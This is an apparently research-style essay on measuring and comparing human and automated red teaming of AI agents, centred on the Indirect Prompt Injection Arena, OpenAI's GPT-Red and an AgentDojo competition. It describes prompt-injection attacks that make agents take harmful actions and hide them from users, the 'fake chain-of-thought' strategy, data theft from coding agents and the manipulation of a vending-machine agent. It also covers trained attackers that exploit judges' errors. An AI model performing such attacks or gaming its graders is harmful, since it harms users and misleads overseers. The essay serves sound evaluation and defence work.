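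An extra requirement can also matter much more for some targets than for others. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, most attacks had to produce a harmful action and hide it from the user. Dziemian and colleagues report that about 16% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the harmful action, and about 53% of those also passed the concealment check on the final reply, for an overall success rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 24% passed the second check, so its overall rate of 0.5% implies that about 2% of attempts produced the harmful action. If researchers scored a program on the action alone but people on both requirements, an equally good program would look about twice as successful as the people against Gemini and about four times as successful against Claude.

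The criterion should also cover what an attacker may change. Wallace and colleagues use programs and language models to reject any GPT-Red attack that breaks the rules, for example by exceeding a length limit. Attacks written by people need to pass the same checks.

### How judge error distorts a comparison

A judge can miss a real success or pass an attack that failed. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the combined effect:

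expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Here a is the true success rate. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successful. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successful.

Suppose that people and a program each truly succeed on 30% of their attempts, and that the judge recognises 90% of the real successes on both sides. However, it wrongly passes 2% of the people's failures and 15% of the program's. The expected rates are:

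- People: 0.90 × 0.30 + 0.02 × 0.70 = 0.284
- Program: 0.90 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.70 = 0.375

The program appears to be nine points ahead, although the two are equally good. Collecting more attempts would only make the false lead look more certain.

A judge can be equally accurate on both sides and still distort the comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two targets both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The expected measured rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge's errors are mostly missed successes on one target and mostly failures counted as successes on the other.

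False positives distort the reported success rate most when real successes are rare. If 1% of attacks work and the judge also passes 2% of the failures, the reported rate will be nearly 3%, and about two-thirds of the reported successes will be mistakes. Repeated attempts make this worse. If a scenario is impossible to break and the judge passes 1% of failures at random, a person who makes ten attempts has about a 10% chance of at least one false success, while a program that makes 100 has a 63% chance.

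Automated attacks may produce more false positives than human ones. Some contain strings of nonsense, which Chouldechova and colleagues suspect can confuse the target into giving replies that look harmful but contain nothing useful. In the jailbreak study by Huang and colleagues, the judge counted replies that contained only a special marker as successful attacks, until the researchers filtered them out. Human attacks could cause more errors of some other kinds. For instance, the judge might miss harm that emerges slowly over a long conversation.

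*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how large the problem can be. Its researchers ran five attack methods on four open models, then had people label 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. People agreed about only 1,437 of them, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless replies the wrong way round.)

Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these replies. This probably makes judges look worse than they usually are, because the first judge had wrongly flagged every harmless reply in the selection. More worryingly, in one comparison, a method that tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request looked the most successful. It ranked last after the researchers multiplied each method's success rate by the share of its flagged replies that people had confirmed as harmful. That correction is incomplete, since nobody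 labelled the replies that the first judge had marked as safe. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because they were sometimes wrong even when they were almost unanimous.

### Attackers that learn the judge's mistakes

An attacker that trains on a judge's scores will learn to do whatever raises them, including exploiting the judge's errors. Against one defence, Nasr and colleagues' trained attacker learned to get a high score by repeating a string many times, although this revealed almost nothing about the defence. The researchers checked all their attacks by hand to exclude such successes. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports that optimised text can substantially inflate model judges' scores, and that the risk depends heavily on the judge model and the wording of its instructions.

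Simple programs can also be poor judges. In early experiments for *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, attackers trained directly against a single pattern-matching detector produced simpler attacks and exploited the scoring more often than attackers trained on varied grading instructions. Such a detector can miss a successful attack that reaches its goal in an unexpected way, or mistake an unfamiliar style of refusal for a success.

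People can also learn how a judge tends to score if they see its verdicts, but they have far fewer attempts to learn from. The best protection is to score the final attacks with a judge that neither side has used for practice. The Arena took a smaller precaution by withholding the attacker's text from the model that scored the assistant's final reply, so an attack written to manipulate the assistant couldn't directly manipulate the judge as well.

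### Blind review and appeals

Researchers can measure judge error by having people review a random sample of verdicts on both human and automated attacks, including verdicts that an attack failed. The reviewers shouldn't know whether a person or a program wrote each attack, which is easiest if they never see the attack. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the labellers saw only the original request and the model's reply.

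The true success rate is then approximately

a ≈ (share passed × share of passes confirmed) + (share failed × share of failures overturned)

In the invented case, the judge passes 37.5% of the program's attempts. Reviewers would confirm about 72% of those passes and overturn about 4.8% of the failures, so the estimated success rate is 0.375 × 0.72 + 0.625 × 0.048, or 0.30. For people, reviewers would confirm 95% of the passes and overturn 4.2% of the failures, which also gives 0.30. If reviewers checked 100 passes and 100 failures from each side, the margin of error would be about four points for the program and three for the people, which is precise enough to cast serious doubt on a nine-point lead.

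Reviewers also make mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a recheck of 90 of its hired labellers' assignments, which found 95% agreement with their verdicts on whether a reply was harmful. Agreement may be harder to reach on specialist subjects, and OpenAI expects people to need more knowledge to judge outputs as models improve.

Appeals are a weaker check than blind review. Competitors in Nasr and colleagues' contest could appeal undeserved failures to human judges, but they had no reason to report undeserved successes. The automated search couldn't appeal at all. If each side has 100 real successes and the initial scoring misses ten of them, people might win back eight on appeal and finish with 98, while the program stays at 90.

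The paper doesn't give the number of appeals. They probably made little difference to its main comparison, which counted a scenario as broken if anyone succeeded once. They could matter more for success rates per submission. Researchers who allow appeals can publish the results with and without them, and review a sample of the program's failures by the same standard.

### Which attacks count as duplicates

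Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, meaning identical text sent to the same model in the same scenario. Under this rule, an attack with one changed character counts as new. Merging attacks with similar meanings would catch small rewordings, but someone has to decide how similar two attacks must be to count as one.

Researchers have to apply any rule for merging similar attacks to failures as well as successes. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts and ten succeed, eight of them with versions of one template. The success rate is 10%. Counting those eight as one leaves three successes in 93 attempts, or 3.2%. But if the 90 failures are also versions of 27 attacks, merging them leaves three successes in 30 attempts, which is 10% again.

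Removing exact duplicates can also hide how many attempts an attack took. Model outputs are partly random, so the same prompt might fail 49 times and work on the fiftieth. Merging those 50 attempts into one would make an attacker who relies on repetition seem to have succeeded on the first try. It is better to count every resend as an attempt and merge duplicates only when measuring variety.

### Matching the denominator

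People rarely submit every attack they try. Arena participants submitted about a quarter of their attempts, so their success rate was 12.8% per submission but 3.2% per attempt. The lower rate counts every unsubmitted attempt as a failure, although nobody judged those attempts and some may have worked.

The success rate per submission depends heavily on how selective people are about what they submit. Suppose two equally skilled people each make 100 attempts, and four of each person's attempts work. If both submit all four, but one submits five attempts in total and the other submits 50, their success rates are 80% and 8%.

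A program can be just as selective. GPT-Red tries attacks on the target, revises them and then submits a final version. In training, Wallace and colleagues discard the earlier tries. Suppose a program like this makes 39 private tests in each of 50 scenarios, submits one final attack per scenario and succeeds with 20 of them. Its success rate is 40% per submission, but 1% across all 2,000 attacks if none of the private tests counts as a success. Comparing the 40% with the Arena's 3.2% would make the program look far better than people, although its rate per attempt is lower than theirs.

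| Human rate | Matching rate for the program |
|---|---|
| Successes divided by all attempts | Includes every attack sent to the target, even private tests |
| Successes divided by submissions | Includes only the attacks it chose to submit after testing |
| Scenarios broken divided by scenarios tried | Covers the same scenarios, with the number of attempts reported for both sides |

Even success rates per submission can measure different things. An Arena participant could submit a response after seeing that the attack had worked, while GPT-Red's final attack in training is tested on a new run of the target. Many of the Arena's successful attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same model, so requiring a new run would have lowered the human rate.

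The denominator also affects how different two targets look. In the Arena, 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, compared with 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5, a 17-fold difference. But participants broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and Claude in 13, so the difference by scenario was less than threefold.

One project may use several definitions of success rate. Wallace and colleagues define it as the share of test cases in which at least one attack works, while a chart in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red shows the average over all attempts. The announcement's 13% for people is a share of scenarios and is unrelated to the Arena's 12.8%, which is a share of submissions.

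### Severity and variety

A success rate gives a trivial failure the same weight as a serious one. In one experiment in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, the goal was to make a model output control codes for a computer terminal. Some of these codes only change how text looks, while others can switch ports on or off, but the detector counted them all equally.

One remedy is to grade successes and publish the whole distribution of grades. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* used a scale from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted anything from 3 upwards as harmful. The distribution would distinguish an attacker with ten 3s from one with ten 5s, though both have ten successes. This scale measures how far the model complied, so instructions that wouldn't work in practice could still score 5. A study of agents could also grade the damage, such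 as how much money the user would have lost.

Variety is harder to measure. These are the main published approaches:

| Measure | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU | Counts the word sequences that each attack shares with the others | Rewording can make one idea look like several |
| Embedding distance | Converts each attack into numbers that represent its meaning, then averages the distance between attacks | Attacks on different topics may use the same trick |
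| Strategy labels | People or models sort the attacks into named strategies | The result depends on the list of strategies and on who applies it |

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that training for diverse embeddings doesn't necessarily produce diverse styles of attack or kinds of harm. Some studies, such as *AutoRed* (2025), measure how far each attack moves from the prompt it started from, as well as how much the attacks differ from one another.

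An average distance can also fail to show how few ideas a set of attacks contains. Suppose the score is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of attacks. A set of 100 attacks made up of 50 copies each of two completely unlike templates contains only two ideas, but it scores about 0.5. A set of 100 different attacks in which every pair has a similarity of 0.5 gets about the same score, though it may contain a hundred ideas.

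Dziemian and colleagues labeled attacks by strategy. One model tagged the submissions, software grouped the tags, and another model condensed the groups into a short list, which the researchers edited down to 27 strategies. The average attempt used four of them, so the labels overlap a lot. Some people sent many attacks that followed a single strategy, and the researchers kept these because they weren't sure how to remove the repetition fairly.

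Variety and success should be reported separately because a method can have one without the other. *OpenRT* (2026) gives automated methods diversity scores from almost zero to 0.82. One method succeeded 97.5% of the time against GPT-5.2 with a diversity score of 0.174, while a more varied one succeeded 11% of the time. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tries to get both by rewarding an attacker for differing from its own past attempts. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, a diversity reward sometimes improved both success and variety, but it also made training unstable and ruined some runs. Without that reward, the trained attackers were slightly less varied than the untrained model.

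There is little recent evidence on whether people or programs produce more varied attacks. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) reports that an automated system's test cases covered a wider range of meanings than existing sets. The comparison included AIR-Bench, a benchmark of prompts curated by people. But a curated benchmark doesn't record what red teamers do when they attack a system, and a wider range of meanings may reflect differences in topic more than in tactics.

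A better test would collect the same number of attacks from humans and automated systems on the same scenarios, then have reviewers sort them by tactic without knowing the source. It should also report variety both for individuals and for the group, because a group of people may owe much of its variety to its size. When Dziemian and colleagues looked for near-identical attacks that worked in several scenarios, they found five clusters, four of which each came from a single person.

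### Novelty and failures nobody listed

Whether an attack is new depends on which earlier attacks researchers compare it with. In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI credits an early version of the model with finding a "novel class" of direct prompt injection called "Fake Chain-of-Thought", which imitates the target's own reasoning. Four months earlier, Dziemian and colleagues had listed a strategy with the same name as the most successful one people used for indirect injection. The claim of novelty may still be right, since direct and indirect injection differ and the early version may have found the idea independently. To count new attacks fairly, researchers would have to choose a collection of earlier attacks and a cut-off date in advance.

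Discovering an unexpected kind of failure is a different skill from breaking a listed scenario. OpenAI's 2024 account of red teaming separates issues, such as hate speech, from specific examples of them and from the attacks that produce those examples. A success rate on a fixed list of scenarios measures only the attacks. Open-ended testing may also turn up behaviour that no existing policy covers. Someone then has to decide whether the behaviour is a failure, which makes it hard to write a scoring rule in advance.

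Researchers can compare human and automated red teams by giving both the same system and no list of goals. Experts who don't know the source would group the confirmed findings into distinct problems, then count those found by people alone, by the program alone and by both. The overlap gives a rough idea of how many problems both missed. If people find 20 problems, the program finds 15 and five are the same, they have found 30 distinct problems between them. Using a standard method for estimating animal populations, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 5, or 60. The method assumes that every problem is equally easy to find and that the two searches are independent. In practice, people and the program will both tend to find the obvious problems, so the true total is probably higher.

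## Reusing and repeating human baselines

Collecting a new human baseline takes weeks and can cost thousands of dollars, so researchers often reuse an old one. They may take a set of prompts, a published success rate or the whole set-up of a past competition. The people who produced an old baseline can't respond to a new target, and the researchers who reuse it often don't explain how they calculated a success rate from it.

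### Archived prompts as a human baseline

Old prompts are the weakest baseline. *AutoRed* used a language model to write harmful questions in the voice of invented characters, such as engineers and pharmacists, and tested the questions on eight models. It compared them with four existing prompt sets, which it labelled "Human Red Teaming". The existing sets succeeded between 0% and 7.7% of the time, depending on the set and the model, while AutoRed's two sets succeeded between 29% and 84% of the time.

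The people who wrote the archived prompts couldn't try them on these eight models, so they had no way to read a refusal, guess what had triggered it and try something else, which is most of what a human red teamer does.

Language models had also produced most of the "human" prompts. *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!* (2022) created HarmfulQ, the smallest of the four sets, by prompting an early OpenAI model to generate 200 toxic questions and removing repetitive ones by hand. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models using Chain of Utterances for Safety-Alignment* (2023) built HarmfulQA, the largest, by prompting ChatGPT, starting with a request for ten educational topics and ten subtopics of each. These two sets contain 2,160 of the 3,173 archived prompts, or about two-thirds.

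One of the attacks that AutoRed classifies as "Automated Red Teaming" used jailbreak techniques that people had designed by hand. It succeeded 30% of the time against GPT-4o, while none of the supposedly human sets exceeded 3.1%. Moving that attack to the human group would have raised the best human result on GPT-4o nearly tenfold.

Prompt selection widened the gap further. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts written mostly by people. The researchers discarded prompts that models didn't refuse, because they wanted requests that a model would answer only if jailbroken. This is sensible for testing jailbreaks, but it also means that the prompts are almost bound to score badly when sent without one.

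AutoRed selected in the opposite direction. It tried an initial batch of prompts on six smaller models, trained a scoring model on the results, and kept only the prompts that this model scored five or six out of six. In one test with 100,000 candidates, 373 scored that high. The same pass rate would have kept about 12 of the 3,173 archived prompts, and those 12 might have done well.

Results for AutoRed's low-scoring prompts suggest how much this filter mattered. Some prompts that had scored zero succeeded 6% to 10% of the time against GPT-4o. After a model rewrote them and the filter selected the best versions, they succeeded about 60% of the time. The original zero-scoring prompts beat the archived sets by only a few points.

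AutoRed's prompts and the archived ones also asked for different things. In one of AutoRed's examples, a dog owner asks which home remedies could replace antibiotics. When the researchers asked Llama 3 70B whether each prompt might lead to a risky answer, it flagged 16% of AutoRed's harder set and at least 96% of every archived set. They think the gap arises because AutoRed's questions hide their intent well. Another possible reason is that many of the questions are only slightly harmful, although the automatic judge agreed fairly well with three human experts on a sample of 200.

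Prompt sets also get weaker with age. AutoRed points out that public sets may end up in models' training data. The "human" success rate measured with the same prompts would then fall every year, even if people were getting better at attacking.

### What the Arena recorded

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena produced a much better record, because its 464 entrants attacked live models and saw the responses. Gray Swan designed the three-week competition with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes. The organisers hid the models' names from entrants, and most attacks had to conceal the harmful action from the user to succeed.

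The scenarios covered agents that used tools such as email or smart-home controls, agents that wrote code, and agents that operated a computer by looking at its screen. Attacks worked in 4.8% of attempts against the tool-using agents, 3.1% against the computer-operating agents and 2.5% against the coding agents. The organisers suspect that the coding agents resisted attacks better because their scenarios came from real transcripts, which may look more like safety training data.

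The models were probably easier to attack than their commercial versions, because the organisers turned off step-by-step reasoning by default and asked companies to remove the separate filters that some normally run alongside their models.

Entrants chose what to attack, and Gemini 2.5 Pro drew about 19,600 attempts while Claude Opus 4.5 drew about 12,000. If nobody broke a scenario on a particular model, it may be because few people tried. The organisers found that the most vulnerable models hadn't systematically attracted more people, which makes the ranking of models more believable. They still advise against using the rates to measure how secure a deployed model is, partly because effort was so uneven.

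The closing date affected the results too. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that entrants kept breaking models at a roughly constant rate. A fourth week would probably have added more successes.

A repeat with different people might give noticeably different rates. The organisers reported a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for the rate for tool-using agents, about as narrow as 90,000 independent attempts would give. But the 50 most active entrants made most of the attempts, so the attempts were far from independent. With a different 50 people, the rate could easily have fallen outside that interval.

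GPT-5.1 received the fewest attempts of the 13 models. The competition ran a pilot with four scenarios and then two main waves covering the other 37, and GPT-5.1 was included only in the second wave. Several models started to break faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because entrants had found a technique that worked and were applying it everywhere. Every model except GPT-5.1 received at least that many attempts, so the competition may have ended before entrants reached this stage with GPT-5.1.

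### OpenAI's comparison on a copy of the Arena

For its own comparison, OpenAI used GPT-5.1 as the target and ran GPT-Red on an internal copy of the Arena. OpenAI's July 2026 announcement reported that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and humans in 13%. The human figure seems to come from the competition's records. Wallace and colleagues describe removing human-written attacks from scenarios and having a model write new ones.

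GPT-5.5, which was trained further to make GPT-Red, roughly matched the human figure when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. It did much better when it could test drafts on the target first, and GPT-Red did better still.

The announcement calls the 84% and the 13% shares of scenarios, while the technical paper calls the same results average attack success rates. Neither document explains how OpenAI calculated the human figure. The Arena's own results make some explanations much less likely than others:

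| What the 13% might be | What the Arena's results show | How likely |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which at least one person broke GPT-5.1 | At least 35% | Ruled out, unless OpenAI rescored or reran the attacks |
| Successes per attempt against GPT-5.1 | No model's rate was above 8.5% | Ruled out, with the same exception |
| Successes per submission | 12.8%, but for all 13 models together | A match would be a coincidence |
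| Average share of scenarios broken by each entrant | No direct evidence | Possible |
| Average success of archived human attacks when rerun on GPT-5.1 | Between 2.5% and 53% on the competition's models | Possible, and the best fit with the paper's description |

The 35% comes from a collection of successful attacks that the organisers compiled after the competition. They included at most nine attacks for each combination of model and scenario, and 109 of the attacks had beaten GPT-5.1. Twelve scenarios could have supplied only 108, so people must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 13. It was tested on at most 37 scenarios, so the human rate is at least 13 of 37, or 35%. If it was tested on only half of them, the rate would be at least 70%. The rate could be as low as 13% only if there were at least 100 scenarios.

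The figure "13% of scenarios" therefore greatly understates how well people did as a group against GPT-5.1. The group's true rate could be well above the 35% minimum, which assumes that nearly every broken scenario supplied the full nine attacks. These counts don't show whether the group's rate was above or below GPT-Red's 84%.

GPT-5.5's result also suggests that the 13% is an average over single attacks. Arena entrants could read each response and try again. If the 13% were the share of scenarios they eventually broke, GPT-5.5 would have matched their combined efforts with one untested attack per scenario. It is much more plausible that one attack from GPT-5.5 was about as good as one archived attack from a person.

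If so, the headline compares one try with many. If all the scenarios were equally difficult, an attacker whose attacks each work 13% of the time would need about 13 independent tries per scenario to succeed at least once in 84% of them. GPT-5.1 also seems to have been fairly easy to break with enough tries. The Decoder reports that success rates on a different Gray Swan benchmark reached 92% against a group of models that included GPT-5.1.

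GPT-Red's success probably wasn't due only to luck over many tries. If the comparison tested GPT-Red's final attack on a new run of the target, as its training did, GPT-Red must have found attacks that worked fairly reliably.

### Whether people and GPT-Red faced the same test

Several conditions differed between the competition and OpenAI's copy, or may have done:

| Condition | People in the Arena | GPT-Red on OpenAI's copy |
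|---|---|---|
| Scenarios with GPT-5.1 as the target | 37 at most | Undisclosed |
| Judge | Usually a program for the harmful action and a model for the final reply | Undisclosed |
| Tries per scenario | Up to each entrant | Undisclosed |
| Target's reasoning | Off by default | Undisclosed |
| View of the scenario | The whole conversation up to the attack | Typically the latest user message and the text to replace |
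| Feedback | The response, with judges' scores for submitted attacks | The response, and possibly word probabilities and judges' comments |
| Knowledge of the target | Model's name hidden | Trained against OpenAI's models |

OpenAI's copy may cover only part of the competition. Wallace and colleagues, describing a later test, say the archived human attacks were based on function calling, a common name for tool use by agents. If the copy left out the coding and computer-use scenarios, the results would apply only to the kind of agent that Arena entrants found easiest to attack.

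A looser judge is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Suppose OpenAI counted harmful actions without checking whether the agent hid them. If only 24% of GPT-Red's successes had passed that check, as with attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in the Arena, its success rate would have fallen to about 20%, still above 13%.

If GPT-5.1 was reasoning during OpenAI's test, GPT-Red probably faced a slightly harder target than people did. Wallace and colleagues ran models with roughly "high" reasoning when they measured robustness, but they don't specify the setting for the comparison with people. The Arena's organisers later reran attacks on two versions of the model Kimi K2, and 30% worked on the version that reasons, compared with 35% on the one that doesn't.

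GPT-Red's budget is harder to determine. Wallace and colleagues mention "a limited number of queries" without giving the limit. They report that GPT-Red beat GPT-5.5 when both made the same number of calls to the testing tool, and that GPT-Red tended to use the tool more. The number of calls may also understate the number of tests. In an example from a different set of scenarios, GPT-Red wrote a script that tested several versions of an attack five times each, instead of making a separate tool call for each version.

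Feedback could have given GPT-Red a further advantage. Wallace and colleagues write, in their general description of the system, that it often received the probability the target gave to each word. An attacker can use these probabilities to tell whether a change made the harmful action more likely, even when the target still refused. Arena entrants saw only what the agent did, although they could read more of the conversation than GPT-Red typically could.

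GPT-Red had also trained against OpenAI's earlier models, up to GPT-5.5. One passage of the paper seems to describe versions up to GPT-5.2 as held out of that training, so GPT-Red may never have trained against GPT-5.1. But it had trained extensively against closely related models, whereas the Arena's entrants didn't know whose model they were attacking.

OpenAI has not disclosed how it calculated the 13%, how many scenarios its copy contains, who or what judged the attacks, how many queries GPT-Red could make, or whether GPT-5.1 used reasoning. Without these details, outsiders cannot tell how much of the 71-point gap comes from better attacks rather than more tries or looser rules.

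### The case for OpenAI's result

GPT-Red is clearly a strong attacker, whatever the 13% means. According to the announcement, the scenarios and goals differed from those it had trained on. The comparison with GPT-5.5 also supports the claim that training improved GPT-Red, because GPT-5.5 could test its drafts on the same target and still succeeded less often.

Wallace and colleagues then tried GPT-Red on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation before attacking the real agent. It got an expensive item's price cut to 50 cents, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. This was one attack on one agent, but the agent was a live system from an outside company, Andon Labs.

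In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each had three runs to try to steal data from a coding agent in ten new scenarios. They did about equally well on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red went on to succeed in harder ones.

Neither test included people, so neither supports the claim that GPT-Red outperforms them. Wallace and colleagues warn in a footnote that the Arena result "does not imply that GPT-Red is universally better than human red-teamers". The announcement gives the 84% and 13% figures without that warning.

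### Why old attacks fail on the same model

Even an archive of successful attacks is an unreliable record, because some of them worked by luck. After the Arena closed, its organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks. When they sent the same text to the same model in the same scenario, attacks that had beaten a Claude or GPT model worked again at least half the time, and the rates were similar for three weaker models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Up to half of these attacks therefore failed when repeated.

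If attack i works with probability p_i, and an archive includes every attack that worked on its only run, the expected success rate on a rerun is

rerun rate = Σ p_i² / Σ p_i

Suppose that people write 50 strong attacks that each work 80% of the time and 950 weak ones that each work 2% of the time. On a single run of each, about 40 strong attacks and 19 weak ones succeed, so 59 go into the archive. On a rerun, about 32 of the strong ones and almost none of the weak ones work again, so about 55% of the archive succeeds again. The target has not changed, but the archive includes 19 weak attacks that succeeded by chance on the first run.

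The effect on the share of scenarios broken depends on how many archived attacks each scenario has. If each attack has a 50% chance of working again, a scenario with one archived attack has a 50% chance of appearing unbroken on the rerun. With nine independent attacks, the chance is one in 512. A single rerun therefore understates human performance most on the hardest scenarios, where people found only one or two attacks that worked.

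Researchers can reduce the problem by running each archived attack several times. The Arena's organisers say they would have preferred repeated runs during the competition too, but that the number of attempts made this impractical.

### Old attacks on other models

When researchers replay an archive on a different model, the result depends heavily on which model the attacks originally beat. The 2,679 attacks succeeded 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL 235B and 2.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks that had originally beaten Opus worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of those that had beaten Qwen worked on Opus.

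Most of the attacks in this collection succeeded against weaker models, because people broke those models more often. It contains 344 attacks that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 that succeeded against Opus. A collection with more of the attacks that succeeded against Opus would make almost any later model look more vulnerable, even if the same people had written all the attacks.

The origin of the attacks also affects how a model compares with others, because the organisers didn't exclude attacks that had already beaten a model from that model's score. If at least half of the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus worked on it again, they account for about a third or more of the roughly 67 successes against it. Without them, the attack success rate for Opus would fall from 2.5% to 1.7% or less.

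The rerun also included Gemini 3 Pro, which nobody had attacked during the competition. The archived attacks succeeded against it 16% of the time, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model seems better defended, since attacks written for Gemini 2.5 Pro are too small a share of the collection to explain the difference. But all the attacks were written for other models, and people who could study Gemini 3 Pro's responses would probably have succeeded more often.

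### Why a competition is hard to repeat

Instead of reusing old attacks, researchers could bring people back to attack the same scenarios, but the original target model may no longer be available. Companies replace and retire models quickly, and OpenAI had moved from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 by July 2026. Even a model that is still available may behave differently than it did in the competition, because the public version may include filters that the organisers had asked the company to turn off.

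The participants change as well. Returning entrants remember what worked, and new ones can read the organisers' published list of 27 strategies, ranked by success rate. So a second group might do better than the first without being more talented.

Gray Swan has chosen to update the test instead of repeating it. Dziemian describes a plan for quarterly competitions with new scenarios and the latest models. CAISI supports this approach in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, arguing that real attackers keep looking for new techniques and tailor them to particular targets, while models are increasingly robust to known attacks.

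New editions keep the human baseline current but make results hard to compare over time. If the human success rate falls from 4% in one edition to 2% in the next, the models may be tougher, the scenarios harder or the entrants weaker. Organisers could help separate these causes by including the same few unpublished scenarios and the same downloadable model in every edition. A company can't withdraw a model that others have already downloaded, so any change in results on those scenarios with that model would have to come from the entrants.

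Outsiders can't easily check the old results either, because Gray Swan has withheld most of the attacks. The British and American institutes receive the full data. AI companies receive the attacks on their own models and on models with downloadable weights, so they can train defences. The public gets the scenarios, the judging system and a small sample of attacks.

This secrecy is reasonable, because published attacks could help criminals, and companies could train their models to resist those exact texts without making them more secure in general. But the public sample makes a poor human baseline. It includes 95 attacks that succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, which Gray Swan chose because they had failed on every closed model tested. Researchers who replay them on those closed models can expect a human success rate close to zero, just as those who send StrongREJECT's prompts without a jailbreak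 can expect mostly refusals.

Checking the 13% wouldn't require publishing any attacks. Gray Swan or the two institutes could use the full data to calculate how many scenarios people broke on GPT-5.1, how many the typical entrant broke, and how often single attempts worked. They could then release only those figures.

### Archived human attacks on GPT-5.6

Wallace and colleagues also replayed archived human attacks from the Arena on GPT-5.6, and none succeeded. The judge recorded one success, but this was a scoring mistake. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks against GPT-5.6 on the copied Arena, it still succeeded in a little under 4% of attempts.

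The competition's entrants never attacked GPT-5.6, which didn't exist when they wrote their attacks, so the results don't show that GPT-Red can break GPT-5.6 and people can't. OpenAI later trained its models against GPT-Red and earlier versions of it. This training covered some of the same ideas as the entrants' attacks, including fake chain-of-thought, the Arena's most successful strategy. On a set of direct prompt injections that used this strategy, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

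GPT-Red's result also shows that GPT-5.6 still had weaknesses that the archived attacks missed. People attacking GPT-5.6 today might find those weaknesses or others. They might succeed more often than GPT-Red, because GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks and had less training against new attacks people might devise. To measure that, researchers would have to let people attack GPT-5.6 itself.

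## Why reported success rates disagree

Nasr and colleagues ran a competition in 2025 in which people attacked live targets, and an automated search attacked 29 of the same scenarios. Whether the people or the automated search had the higher success rate depends on how the people's results are combined.

### Opposite verdicts from 29 scenarios

The scenarios came from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which AI agents do simulated office tasks and attackers plant instructions in what the agents read. Each scenario combined one task with a particular model and defence. The search could send up to 800 queries per scenario.

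| Human result | People | Search | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 100% | 69% | People |
| Best of the three people who tried all 29 | 75% | 69% | That person |
| The other two who tried all 29 | Below 69% | 69% | Search |

The share of human submissions that worked was much lower, with a median of 3.6% across the 60 combinations of task, model and defence in the paper's tables. The search's 69% isn't directly comparable because it is a share of scenarios. If the search used all 800 queries in each of the nine scenarios it failed to break, fewer than 0.3% of its queries produced a first success. Even that figure isn't exactly comparable with the human rate, which also includes repeat successes on challenges that people had already broken.

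The 100% success rate counts a scenario as broken if any participant broke it. The competition had over 500 participants, though usually fewer than 500 tried any one scenario, while the automated search ran once, with no restarts. Nasr and colleagues also describe the group as more efficient, with the best participant needing as few as 50 queries, but that figure leaves out everyone else's queries. If 200 people sent 50 queries each, the group would have sent 10,000, compared with the search's 800.

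Chance is unlikely to explain the group's nine-scenario lead. If the group and the search were equally likely to win each scenario on which they differed, one of them would win all nine once in 256 times. But more runs of the search might have closed much of the gap. Nasr and colleagues say that the search's results varied a lot between runs and that restarts would probably help significantly. If every run had an independent 69% chance of breaking each scenario, three runs would break 97% of them, though the figure would be lower if some scenarios were harder than others.

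The best individual's lead over the search is much weaker evidence, because it amounts to about two scenarios out of 29. The search's 69% is 20 scenarios. The person's 75% doesn't match any whole number of scenarios, but the closest is 22 (75.9%). The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 58–88% for the person and 51–83% for the search. Both attacked the same scenarios, which makes the comparison a little stronger, but not enough to show that the person was better. Even if their results differed on only two scenarios, one of two equally good attackers would win both half the time.

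Small samples can reliably reveal only large differences in success rates. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), which describes 400 runs of AI attackers against one vulnerable system, calculates that comparing two groups of 30 runs gives about an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 50% and 86%.

The three people who tried all 29 scenarios were also unrepresentative, because they were unusually persistent and the comparison excluded any stronger attacker who skipped even one scenario. Competitors spent more effort on some scenarios than on others, and Nasr and colleagues say the individual comparison would be more reliable if everyone had made the same number of attempts on each.

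The search had better information about the defences than the competitors did. Competitors didn't know which model they faced or that a defence might be running, although they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. When a filter protected the model, the search received the filter's confidence score and its decision on whether to flag the attack. Such information can raise the success rate a lot. MELON is a defence that runs the agent a second time with a harmless request and checks whether it repeats any actions. Against MELON on one model, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about how the defence worked, and 95% with full information.

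The 69% also depends on which scenarios overlapped with the competition. The search's average success rate was 84% across all 32 pairings of a model with a defence (or with none) that it attacked, and 65% against GPT-5 Mini alone.

### Human success rates of 0.0%

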